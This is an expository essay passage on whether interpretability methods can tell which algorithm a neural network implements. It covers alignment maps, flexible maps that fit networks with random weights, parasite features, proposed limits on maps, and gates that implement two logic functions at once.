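1. Number the sixteen hidden vectors from 1 to 16, and let φ send vector k to (k, k, k). The proof requires only that different vectors differ in every coordinate, and repeating the number is an easy way to achieve this. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
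2. To read B1, find the input whose number is in the first coordinate and work out whether its first two items are equal. Read B2 from the second coordinate in the same way.
3. Now consider a swap. The base input 1011 is number 12 and the source input 0001 is number 2, so copying B1 from the source turns (12, 12, 12) into (2, 12, 12). No input produces this mixed vector, but it contains enough information to work out the circuit's answer. B1 is 1 for input 2, B2 is 1 for input 12, and so C is 1.
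4. Find a hidden vector that no input produces and that makes the remaining layers output 1. Let φ⁻¹ send (2, 12, 12) to that vector.
5. Do the same for every other mixed vector, using a new hidden vector each time so that φ stays invertible.

There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of numbers, and 16 of them are the unmixed vectors from ordinary runs. The analyst has to carry out the fourth step for each of the other 4,080. The finished map is a lookup table that contains the circuit's output for every possible swap.

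There are always enough hidden vectors for this. By the third assumption, at least one hidden vector produces the required answer with a clear margin. The network is continuous, so every point in some small ball around that vector produces the same answer. The ball contains more points than even an infinite list could include. The vectors from ordinary runs and the mixed vectors can all be listed, so the ball always contains points that are neither. The same argument works when there are infinitely many inputs.

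If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the analyst repeats the construction in each layer. The spare coordinate is never swapped, so it always carries a record of what happened earlier, and later variables can be worked out from it. The unassigned coordinates in this construction therefore matter a good deal to behaviour.

The construction does not depend on how the network solves the task. When the items are 0s and 1s, the equality circuit outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s is even. An algorithm that compares A1 with A3, and A2 with A4, therefore gives the same answers on all sixteen inputs. Under this algorithm, (2, 12, 12) should lead to 0, because A1 and A3 are equal in 0001 but A2 and A4 differ in 1011. The analyst only has to map that mixed vector to a hidden vector that produces 0. The same layer of the same network then has an IIA of 100% for both algorithms.

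The first hidden layer of the small ReLU network loses information. It maps the inputs 0000 and 1100 to the same values, (0, 0, 0, 0), so copying those values from either input must have the same effect. But A1 and A3 are equal in 0000 and different in 1100, so the second algorithm predicts opposite answers after the two swaps. No alignment map can therefore match this network to that algorithm, just as no labelling could turn x′ = u/2 into a parity machine. The theorem covers networks in which every layer preserves the whole input, and discarding irrelevant details rules out some algorithms.

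The proof needs the assumption that the network solves the task only to cover runs without an intervention. In those runs φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the output is the network's own answer. After a swap from a different input, the answer comes from the lookup table. Analysts usually compute IIA from swaps alone, so in principle a network that gets every ordinary input wrong could still score 100%.

### Equality tests with flexible maps

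The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment. Each of the four items was now a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. It answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly.

They compared three kinds of alignment map. For the simplest, they left the activations unchanged and searched for the best group of units for each variable. The second was linear and could only rotate or reflect the hidden vector. The third was a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a neural network designed to be easy to invert. They trained the maps on 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

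With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also found. With the RevNet, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The network was the same in both tests, so the apparent location of the variables depended on which map the analyst allowed. The drop with linear maps is therefore not enough to show that the network had used the two equalities by the third layer and no longer needed them.

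Sutter and colleagues also fitted maps to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. The most complex RevNet reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer. This result, the best of five runs, is fair evidence that such a map can be found, but it doesn't show how often a search would succeed. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

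In a further experiment, they knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it in. The inputs formed three pairs, and the correct answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. There are two natural ways to compute this:

| Algorithm | First variable | Second variable | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | first and middle pairs both match | middle and last pairs both match | either variable is true |
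| And-Or | middle pair matches | at least one outer pair matches | both variables are true |

The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input but can give different outputs after a swap. Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that swaps in its second layer followed And-Or-And, and another so that they followed And-Or. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored perfectly from that layer on in both networks, while the wrong one scored only about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With RevNets, the difference almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second.

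This is stronger evidence than the result for random weights. A high score on a random network shows that a flexible map can supply structure the network lacks. Here the network had a definite algorithm, and tests using flexible maps could no longer distinguish that algorithm from a rival.

### Language models with random weights

Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. A typical text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana".

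The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The model should answer with the second name introduced if the pattern is ABAB, and the first if it is ABBA. In each test, they swapped half the coordinates in the model's middle layer.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The scores were somewhat lower for the two smallest models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training had compressed these models' hidden vectors into a few directions, which made the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

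In the largest model, they followed how the scores changed during training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | When its IIA was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Linear | only in the fully trained model |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | later in training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | for much of training, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 8 layers | at every step, including with random weights |

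An analyst who used only the largest RevNet could not have told whether the model had learned anything. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task by itself.

These maps weren't always easy to train. For the smallest model with random weights, the error stayed level for about 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. The two smaller models needed extra numerical precision. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately trained copies of the largest model, they couldn't match the algorithm to one copy that had learned the task, and suspected that they had trained the map poorly. The maps for random models also failed on names absent from their training data.

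### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

For one algorithm in the equality experiment, IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. This algorithm copies the first item into a variable and then computes the answer from this copy and the other three items in a single step.

The network might have lost information about the first item, which would break the second assumption. To check, Sutter and colleagues compared the hidden vectors for 1,280,000 random inputs and repeated the test with ten random seeds. They never found two inputs with the same vector, so the information was probably still there.

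The first item was, however, much harder to recover. Among inputs that agreed on both equalities, the closest two vectors were 0.085 apart before the first layer and 0.00033 apart in the third. Among inputs that disagreed on at least one, the smallest distance fell from 0.16 to 0.015. Training had thus kept inputs with different equalities fairly well apart, while pressing together inputs that differed only in details the task doesn't need. A map that recovers the first item has to magnify the tiny differences left between them.

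The map's size also mattered. The RevNet reached more than 99% on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not get above 55% when it was trained on the full set. It was evidently large enough to memorize a short table but not the huge one that the proof describes.

Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions that the theorem guarantees, and that even RevNets with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, and of the copy of the largest Pythia model on which the search failed. But in the main results for the two equalities and for indirect object identification, RevNets came close to perfect scores, in some cases on networks with random weights.

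The experiments show that flexible maps can match a network to several algorithms that it doesn't use, but because of this failure, they don't show that a map of practical size can match it to every algorithm. The successful algorithms had variables with two values, whereas the first item was a list of four continuous numbers. Variables with few values may be easier for a map to imitate, although Sutter and colleagues did not test this separately.

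### Comparison with Putnam's rock

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. The proof's alignment maps are fixed before any test, unlike Putnam's labels for the rock. They cover untried inputs and give the right result whenever an experimenter swaps one or more variables. The counterfactual objections that worked against Putnam's rock argument therefore fail here.

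But the theorem applies to far fewer systems, because the network has to keep its whole input in every layer and give the same answers as the algorithm. A rock does neither, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a rock runs the parity machine or a word processor. "Any algorithm" also includes only algorithms that give the right answers and are small enough to fit. For example, a network that reports parity does not match a machine that counts 1s in threes and reports the count.

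Chalmers's result about input memories is the closer comparison, because Sutter and colleagues' second assumption makes each layer an input memory. Chalmers required separate physical regions, which ruled out two copies of the storing system because neither copy could affect the other.

An alignment map φ removes this obstacle. The first and second coordinates are separate only after φ is applied, and each may depend on every unit in the layer. When the analyst changes the first coordinate from 12 to 2, φ⁻¹ can give every unit a new value. The variables then interact correctly, but they do so through the analyst's map.

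The records also grow as they did in Chalmers's example. In the layer with three coordinates, a mixed vector can record three inputs. If the next layer also holds two variables and a spare coordinate, its vectors can record nine inputs, which gives about 69 billion (16⁹) combinations. The growth stops because a network, unlike Chalmers's system, has a fixed number of layers. The theorem's real-valued activations can hold records of any length, but a computer typically uses 16 or 32 bits for each activation, which limits how much it can record.

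Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have some corresponding internal structure. They read the proof as a method for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. To use this method, though, the analyst must already know the algorithm's answer to every swap, because φ⁻¹ has to contain those answers before the first experiment.

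## Limiting what the analyst's map may do

An alignment map has to be flexible enough to find a variable that a network spreads over many units, but if it is too flexible, the variable may come from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers and philosophers have proposed limits on the map's mathematical form, its complexity, and the physical states it may group together. Others ask what we can predict or prove with the resulting explanation. Each limit excludes only some contrived matches.

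### The case for linear maps

A linear map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotations are linear maps that also preserve distances. The main argument for linear maps is that the next layer usually begins with weighted sums too, so it can immediately use a variable that lies along one direction in the activation space. If a variable takes ten nonlinear steps to decode, an analyst may be able to recover it even though the next layer can't. Geiger and colleagues describe similar reasoning in neuroscience, where researchers treat linear decoding as a sign that a later brain region could read the same information.

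Linear maps have also worked well in practice. A rotation revealed the two equalities in the trained equality network, which no grouping of individual units did. Researchers have since used linear maps to study how language models handle arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax.

Linear maps also have less room to memorize answers. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable angles, far too few to store the answers to the 1,280,000 swaps in the equality experiment. This protection weakens as networks grow, since a rotation of 2,000 units has about two million angles.

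But a network need not store its variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no linear map could separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

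An analyst who allows only linear maps could miss such variables. In one of Sutter and colleagues' networks, the linear score for an algorithm rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the score with RevNets, their flexible nonlinear maps, stayed close to perfect. They hypothesize that the network may first have stored the variables in a simple form and later changed to a nonlinear code.

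### A swap that uses the wrong units

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem for subspace patching, which swaps activations along a few chosen directions.

Consider a network that reads a number x, has the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also contains x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

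Suppose an analyst swaps activations along the diagonal between the first two units. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, the hidden vector changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 5. The swap reads x from a unit that has no effect on the output and uses it to turn on a unit that is otherwise always off. Because the swap gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, the diagonal still appears to be where the network stores x.

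According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions because they rely on the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied the same year that a swap can use the null space and still be faithful, because a network may store a real variable along a direction that lies partly in that space.

The small network illustrates this point too. It writes x along the diagonal between the first and third units. A swap along this diagonal changes (3, 0, 3) to (5, 0, 5), which is the vector for an input of 5. Later layers don't use half of this change, but the swap is still faithful. A better reason to reject the earlier swap is that no ordinary input produces (4, 1, 3). But this test doesn't catch every misleading swap, because a misleading swap can produce a vector that the network also produces for other inputs.

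### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by a team that again includes Sutter, extends the problem to directions that are both active in the network's normal work. The team's explanation starts from what a linear map does during a swap. If r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of the inverse matrix, swapping the first coordinate changes the base vector h_b to

h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

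where h_s is the source vector. The swap measures how far the source differs from the base along r, and then moves the base by that amount along w. The analyst can therefore read along one direction and write along another, as long as r · w = 1. If r sorts the inputs into groups, and w includes a direction that changes the output, the swap links the two even if the network never does. The team calls the result a parasite feature.

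Their example is a nonsense grammar rule: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". Suppose a language model places masculine subjects near −1 and feminine subjects near +1 along a gender direction. Along a separate direction for verb number, values below −1 produce "is" and values above +1 produce "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both lie at −2 along the number direction.

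The analyst reads along the gender direction and writes along gender plus twice verb number. Swapping from a feminine source into a masculine sentence moves the verb coordinate by about 4, from −2 to 2, and the model produces "are". If two masculine subjects differ by at most 0.1 in gender, swapping them moves the verb coordinate by at most 0.2, so the model still produces "is". In this example, any multiplier between about 1.6 and 10 would work. The team proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever, relative to the distances along the output direction, the groups are compact enough and far enough apart.

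A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. The analyst can choose the diagonal between gender and verb number, but the verb coordinate then moves by only half the gender difference. In the example, the verb coordinate moves from −2 to about −1, which is not enough to produce "are". If the two genders were at −5 and +5, it would move from −2 to about 3, which would be enough. Rotations can therefore also find parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

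The theorem's proof doesn't cover this example. For swaps within a group, the proof counts an unchanged output as correct, which is justified only if the network's ordinary answers already agree with the algorithm. They don't agree here, because a competent model predicts "is" after "the woman". A researcher could reject the nonsense rule from the network's outputs alone.

The experiments show that parasite features occur in real models. The team used maps that rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a further linear map to just two of its coordinates. After training these maps on 400 pairs of sentences, the team found the nonsense rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, swaps using the extended maps multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations alone. In GPT2-medium, rotations alone did slightly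 better than the extended maps, with a factor of about 13, so an analyst who uses only rotations can also be misled.

### A carry that may not be there

A parasite feature does more harm when the algorithm is plausible. One hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark was that language models might add two-digit numbers with a carry variable, which is true when the last digits add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. If it uses this variable, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find the variable, but attempts with the extended maps appeared to succeed.

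The team behind *Parasite Features* gives three reasons to doubt the result:

- With the same kind of map, the carry could raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6% in every case. Nobody thinks that Llama adds 7 when it carries, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this variable.
- The team moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs.
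- Removing the two-dimensional space lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13.

The drop of 0.3 points is a little larger than expected from random removal, so the model may make some use of the space. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce a carry, so a model that relied on this space for carrying should have made far more mistakes without it. The team acknowledges that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama could also store a real carry variable nonlinearly.

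The definition of a parasite feature still involves some judgement. It requires the two directions to operate independently within the network, but the team doesn't fully define independence and gives only conditions that should normally be enough for it. Independence is easy to judge for gender and verb number in English. It is harder to judge for a carry and a change of 10, which belong together in any competent method of addition, so the case against the carry variable depends on the experiments.

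### Simple maps

Another proposal is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize complicated ones. Earlier work on probes used the same idea, because a powerful probe may learn the property by itself, much as a powerful alignment map may learn the algorithm.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. Each word receives a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, Arora and colleagues later applied the method to causal abstraction. The experiments in which Llama's carry added numbers other than 10 similarly test whether a map can also fit an algorithm the model is not using.

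Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to measure a probe by its description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the network's activations, and the sender wants to transmit 10,000 yes-or-no labels. The sender can transmit the labels directly, or transmit a probe together with corrections for its mistakes:

| Method | Bits for the probe | Bits for labels or corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
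| Labels only | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simple probe, 95% accurate | 500 | 2,864 | 3,364 |
| Flexible probe, 100% accurate | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

In this invented example, the flexible probe has perfect accuracy but is worse than no probe. A researcher could score an alignment map similarly, by adding the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its predictions about swaps. A lookup table for every swap would score badly because it takes many bits to describe.

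Sutter and colleagues' results give some support for preferring simple maps. As training went on in their largest Pythia model, a map needed fewer layers to match the algorithm. The complexity a map needs is a useful measurement in itself, since it changes when the network learns the task.

Simple maps also distinguished two algorithms better than complicated ones did. In a network trained on the task with three pairs of inputs, even a very small one-layer RevNet matched the And-Or-And algorithm almost perfectly. No one-layer RevNet of any width tested perfectly matched the rival And-Or algorithm in the network's second layer. With ten layers, the RevNets matched both algorithms almost perfectly everywhere. The one-layer results are a promising sign that And-Or-And describes the network better, but they depend on limiting the map to one layer, and nothing in the theory justifies that limit.

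Sutter and colleagues admit they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The linear map's score followed their language model's performance more closely than the RevNet's score did. This inclines them to think that the model stores the variable linearly, but they cannot justify the inference formally. The earlier debate about probes did not settle this question either. Some researchers responded by reporting accuracy at many levels of complexity, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff but leaves open which level describes the network.

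Requiring a simple map does not exclude parasite features, because the maps that found them added only a small linear adjustment to a rotation. It may also exclude real variables with complicated codes. Description length also depends on the language used. Digit-counting is complicated to describe in terms of the storing system's variable x, but a language with a basic symbol for "x has an even number of 1s" could describe it briefly.

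### When the map does the computing

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson approaches this question through computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. Suppose somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess, provided we translate chess positions into movements of water and the results back into moves. Aaronson asks whether using the waterfall makes it any easier to find good moves. If the translation program would need just as much computation without the waterfall, then the program is what finds the moves.

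*Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* (Manheim, 2024) applies a related argument to Putnam's rock. An analyst could match any run of any machine to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on by letting each number stand for the step with that number. But the analyst would have to run the machine somewhere else to find out what each number stands for, so the numbers contribute nothing to the computation. With an ordinary computer, by contrast, the analyst can read off the states using a mapping that is simple compared with the program.

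Manheim also argues that mapping every possible machine would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. This is provably impossible in general. The argument is weaker against Putnam, because he needs labels only for a finite part of a run.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that a finished mapping is passive, so whatever happens afterwards must still happen in the physical object. Manheim replied that writing down answers in advance does not change where they were worked out. Another reader thought the argument ruled out some interpretations but gave no objective way to choose among the rest. Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong a word for the general claim, but not for the claim that a rock runs arbitrary programs.

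A third reader proposed a ratio to measure how much of the structure the object supplies. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a record of the computation when given a record of the object's states, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints the same record without that input. A ratio near 0 would mean that the object supplies most of the structure, and a ratio near 1 would mean that it supplies almost none. The measure is informative only for complex computations, because a run like ABABABA has such a short description that the object has hardly anything to supply.

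The complexity argument correctly distinguishes the two parity devices. Reading parity from the latch takes one look, however long the input string was. The other system stores the string, so after n symbols, reading parity from it means counting up to n digits, which is as much work as counting the 1s in the string itself.

The argument is less helpful for the variables interpretability researchers usually look for. Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, but a trained network has a fixed size, and the variables proposed for it are often very easy to compute. Checking whether two items are equal, or whether names appear in the order ABAB, takes so little work that a simple map can do it alone. A map that does hard computing explains little about the network, but a simple map may also explain little, because it could be doing all the computing the task requires.

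Finding a map can also be much harder than using it. Some computers can process encrypted data without decrypting it. A short program can read their states with the key, but nobody could feasibly read them without it. The difficulty of finding a map is therefore a poor reason to deny that a system implements an algorithm. The relevant quantity is how much computation the map performs when applied.

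### Natural groupings

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that the physical states grouped under one computational label should form a natural group. This requirement matches most people's intuitions, and it would allow the latch's two positions but exclude Putnam's disjunctions and the scattered even values of the storing system. But Geiger and colleagues point out that an account of explanation based on manipulation and control can't justify the requirement by itself, because an unnatural grouping can give just as much control over a network.

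In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a theorem that makes part of the idea precise. It concerns explanations in which each variable depends on its own block of coordinates. The only changes of coordinates that preserve every such explanation are invertible changes within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates in which the analyst keeps track of where each block went.

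Their example has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1 and stand for two separate variables. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match, and y₂, which equals x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 is a simple intervention on one of the original coordinates. In the new coordinates, the same operation copies the value of y₂ into y₁, so its result depends on y₂. The analyst also needs both y₁ and y₂ to recover x₁.

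This gives a clear sense in which the new coordinates mix two variables, but it doesn't identify the natural coordinates. Applying the same rule to y₁ and y₂ gives back x₁ and x₂, so an analyst who had started with y₁ and y₂ would find that x₁ and x₂ were the mixed ones. The theorem shows which changes are harmless once the analyst has chosen the blocks, but it doesn't determine which blocks to choose.

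In a neural network, counting only individual units as natural is too restrictive, but counting every direction as natural lets in parasite features. Zaghw and colleagues point towards a different kind of evidence in a small experiment with synthetic data. They translated interventions on blocks in one network into interventions on a separately trained network, and the effects were approximately the same. A grouping that recurs in independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one analyst's map, although shared architecture or data could also explain it.

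### Maps that work on new cases

A map that only stores answers should fail on inputs it hasn't covered. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". In their main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. They then repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing.

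RevNets had matched the algorithm perfectly to the model with random weights when names were shared, but with new names, not even complex maps could match it to that model. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly with new names, and the linear map did reasonably well. Using new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original test could not do even with the same type of map.

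This is probably the best evidence that a suitable test can make flexible maps informative, but it comes from one model and one task. Testing on new inputs is not enough to make them informative. In the equality experiment, the random test inputs were almost certainly all new, yet a RevNet still did well on a network with random weights. The new names were a harder test because they differed from the training names in a way that the map had not learned to handle.

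Parasite features can pass even this harder test. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant." The team trained a map to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They then tested it on new nouns, such as "concert" and "buffet", and on new adjectives. Swapping the topic still made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The parasite feature worked on new nouns because Llama had already learned a direction that separates food from entertainment, so the map didn't have to learn to classify them.

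Geiger and colleagues accept contrived matches as implementations, but they want an explanation to predict how the network itself will behave in new circumstances, a stricter requirement that contrived matches are unlikely to meet. On an equality problem with new symbols, the network would have to assign "same" or "different" correctly without the analyst's help, and there is little reason to expect this if the variables are unrelated to how it works.

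The sentiment map fails the stricter test. It implies that changing "concert" to "buffet" should make Llama's judgement more negative, and a researcher could check this without any swap by giving the model both sentences. The carry variable is harder to reject this way, because an algorithm with a carry gives the right answers to ordinary sums.

Geiger and colleagues' main evidence that real variables help with prediction comes from Huang and colleagues, who studied altered versions of a task. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used, and checking for this predicted their behaviour where other methods could fail. This supports using variables located with linear maps, but it does not compare them with variables located with unrestricted maps. To show that contrived matches predict worse, someone would have to test both kinds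 of variable on the same altered tasks.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A good explanation might also make it easier to prove things about a network. Gross and colleagues explored this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by training small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proving lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would prove such a bound, but the number of inputs grows very quickly. An account of the network's mechanism is useful if it gives a shorter proof.

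Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful accounts led to tighter limits. Their main difficulty was that small errors with no recognizable pattern added up over a proof and weakened the result.

In the one-unit parity network, an explanation can save a lot of testing. Running the network on all 1,048,576 strings of length 20 would prove nothing about strings of length 21. A researcher who uses the "even" and "odd" regions needs only four checks to cover strings of every length, one for where each of the two symbols sends each region.

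An unrestricted alignment map offers no such saving. The theorem that guarantees such a map exists assumes that the network solves the task, so the map cannot help prove that it does. Another advantage of a proof is that a contrived explanation cannot make a false limit provable. But a proof about accuracy may omit internal details that do not affect the network's answers but that a researcher may still want to know.

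### Disturbing what the explanation leaves out

Most explanations assign some parts of a network to variables and assume the rest is irrelevant. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking this assumption matters. They built ten systems with known explanations, altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched, and applied more than thirty measures to see which ones detected the mismatch.

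Measures reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones only when they used interventions, including interventions on the parts the explanation left out. Interchange intervention accuracy checks only the outputs, so an explanation can score perfectly even if its intermediate variables behave wrongly. The team's own measure, the causal abstraction error, checks both the variables and the omitted parts. It passed every test and sometimes needed only 30 sampled interventions.

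This is a good reason to disturb more of a network than an explanation mentions. However, Méloux and colleagues built the maps between systems and explanations by hand, so the benchmark does not test a flexible map trained to score well. The lookup table for the equality circuit could still pass a check on its spare coordinate, because the analyst can fill in the table so that changing this coordinate never affects the answer.

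### Whether these limits make the result observer-relative

The results of several of these tests don't depend on what the analyst wants. For example, removing a subspace from Llama either makes it worse at addition or doesn't, and a map either works on new names or fails. But someone still has to decide which names to try, which behaviour to predict, which property to prove, and how much complexity to accept.

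Geiger and colleagues welcome this dependence on purposes. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also describe a network that follows the equality circuit except for one pair of different items, which it treats as the same. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated circuit that includes this exception. The simpler circuit may still be the better explanation, for instance if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. A researcher who wants to reproduce the network's present behaviour exactly would choose the more complicated circuit.

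This doesn't make the result observer-relative in the strong sense, in which nothing in the system favours one description over another. A researcher who only needs to control a random Pythia model on a fixed list of names can use a RevNet that would be useless to a colleague who needs predictions for new names. But both can agree on where the map works, because that depends only on the model and the map.

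The limit on complexity is harder to defend this way. A researcher can say which new inputs matter and why, but no stated purpose yet explains why a map should have one layer instead of four. If the only evidence for an algorithm is a high score with a four-layer map but not with a one-layer map, the researcher can't yet tell how much of the algorithm came from the map.

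## When several machines fit the same system

Even if researchers agreed on which maps to exclude, more than one machine could remain. Some devices match two machines under groupings that are equally simple and natural, so researchers cannot use a rule against contrived maps to choose between the machines.

### A gate with three voltages

A logic gate is an electronic component that receives two signals, each standing for 0 or 1, and sends out a third. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0. Shagrir describes a gate that is both. Its signals can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (5 to 10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

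An observer who wants only two symbols has to group two of the bands together. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover all nine cases:

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
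| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column matches an AND gate in every row, and the fourth matches an OR gate. Grouping low with high doesn't give a gate, because inputs with the same labels would produce outputs with different labels. Two low inputs produce a low output, but a low and a high input produce a middle one. The device's behavior therefore rules out this grouping but not the other two.

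Both remaining readings satisfy the conditions that excluded Putnam's rock. They cover every input, including untried ones, and they follow the causal relations among the voltages. Each splits the voltages into two unbroken ranges, so both also meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement of natural grouping. Both tolerate noise. If the gate's middle output is about 3.75 volts, a disturbance of 1 volt in either direction changes neither reading.

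An ordinary two-voltage AND gate becomes an OR gate if an engineer lets the high voltage stand for 0 and the low voltage for 1, and *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) points out that engineers can just as well use it that way. A sceptic might therefore say that AND and OR are the same machine with the names swapped. Papayannopoulos and colleagues treat this relabelling as a separate kind of indeterminacy, which changes what the states mean but not how they are grouped. A slide rule similarly adds two lengths, but the user reads off a product because the lengths stand for logarithms.

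Their own three-band gate is a counterexample to the sceptic's view. It outputs a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. Grouping the middle band with high makes it an OR gate, while grouping it with low makes it an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. Swapping the names 0 and 1 cannot turn one into the other, because XOR gives each output for two of the four input pairs, while OR gives 0 for one pair and 1 for three.

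Shagrir also shows that the two readings can assign different computations to a whole circuit. A companion gate outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a middle voltage otherwise. This is an AND gate under both groupings. Suppose four gates form a row, alternating the companion gate with the original one, and each gate combines the previous output with a new input. With the boundary at 5 volts, all four gates compute AND, but with the boundary at 2.5 volts, the second and fourth compute OR.

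For example, if the first gate receives 3 and 8 volts and the other three receive new inputs of 1, 8 and 1 volts, every gate outputs a middle voltage. With the boundary at 5 volts, all four outputs are 0, and with the boundary at 2.5 volts, all four are 1. Each result is correct for the circuit defined by that boundary.

Not every pair of circuits can share a device in this way. A three-band gate cannot be both an OR gate with the boundary at 5 volts and an AND gate with the boundary at 2.5, because for one low and one high input its output would have to be both above 5 volts and below 2.5. A fourth band would remove this obstacle by giving each combination of the two circuits' values its own band, but the result would be much like two separate circuits that share their wires. Chalmers already accepted cases of that sort, such as a computer that runs two programs at once.

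Shagrir calls the general phenomenon simultaneous implementation, and uses it to argue against the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. On that view, a device built from such gates might have two minds. Whether or not that argument succeeds, one system can implement several computations at once.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

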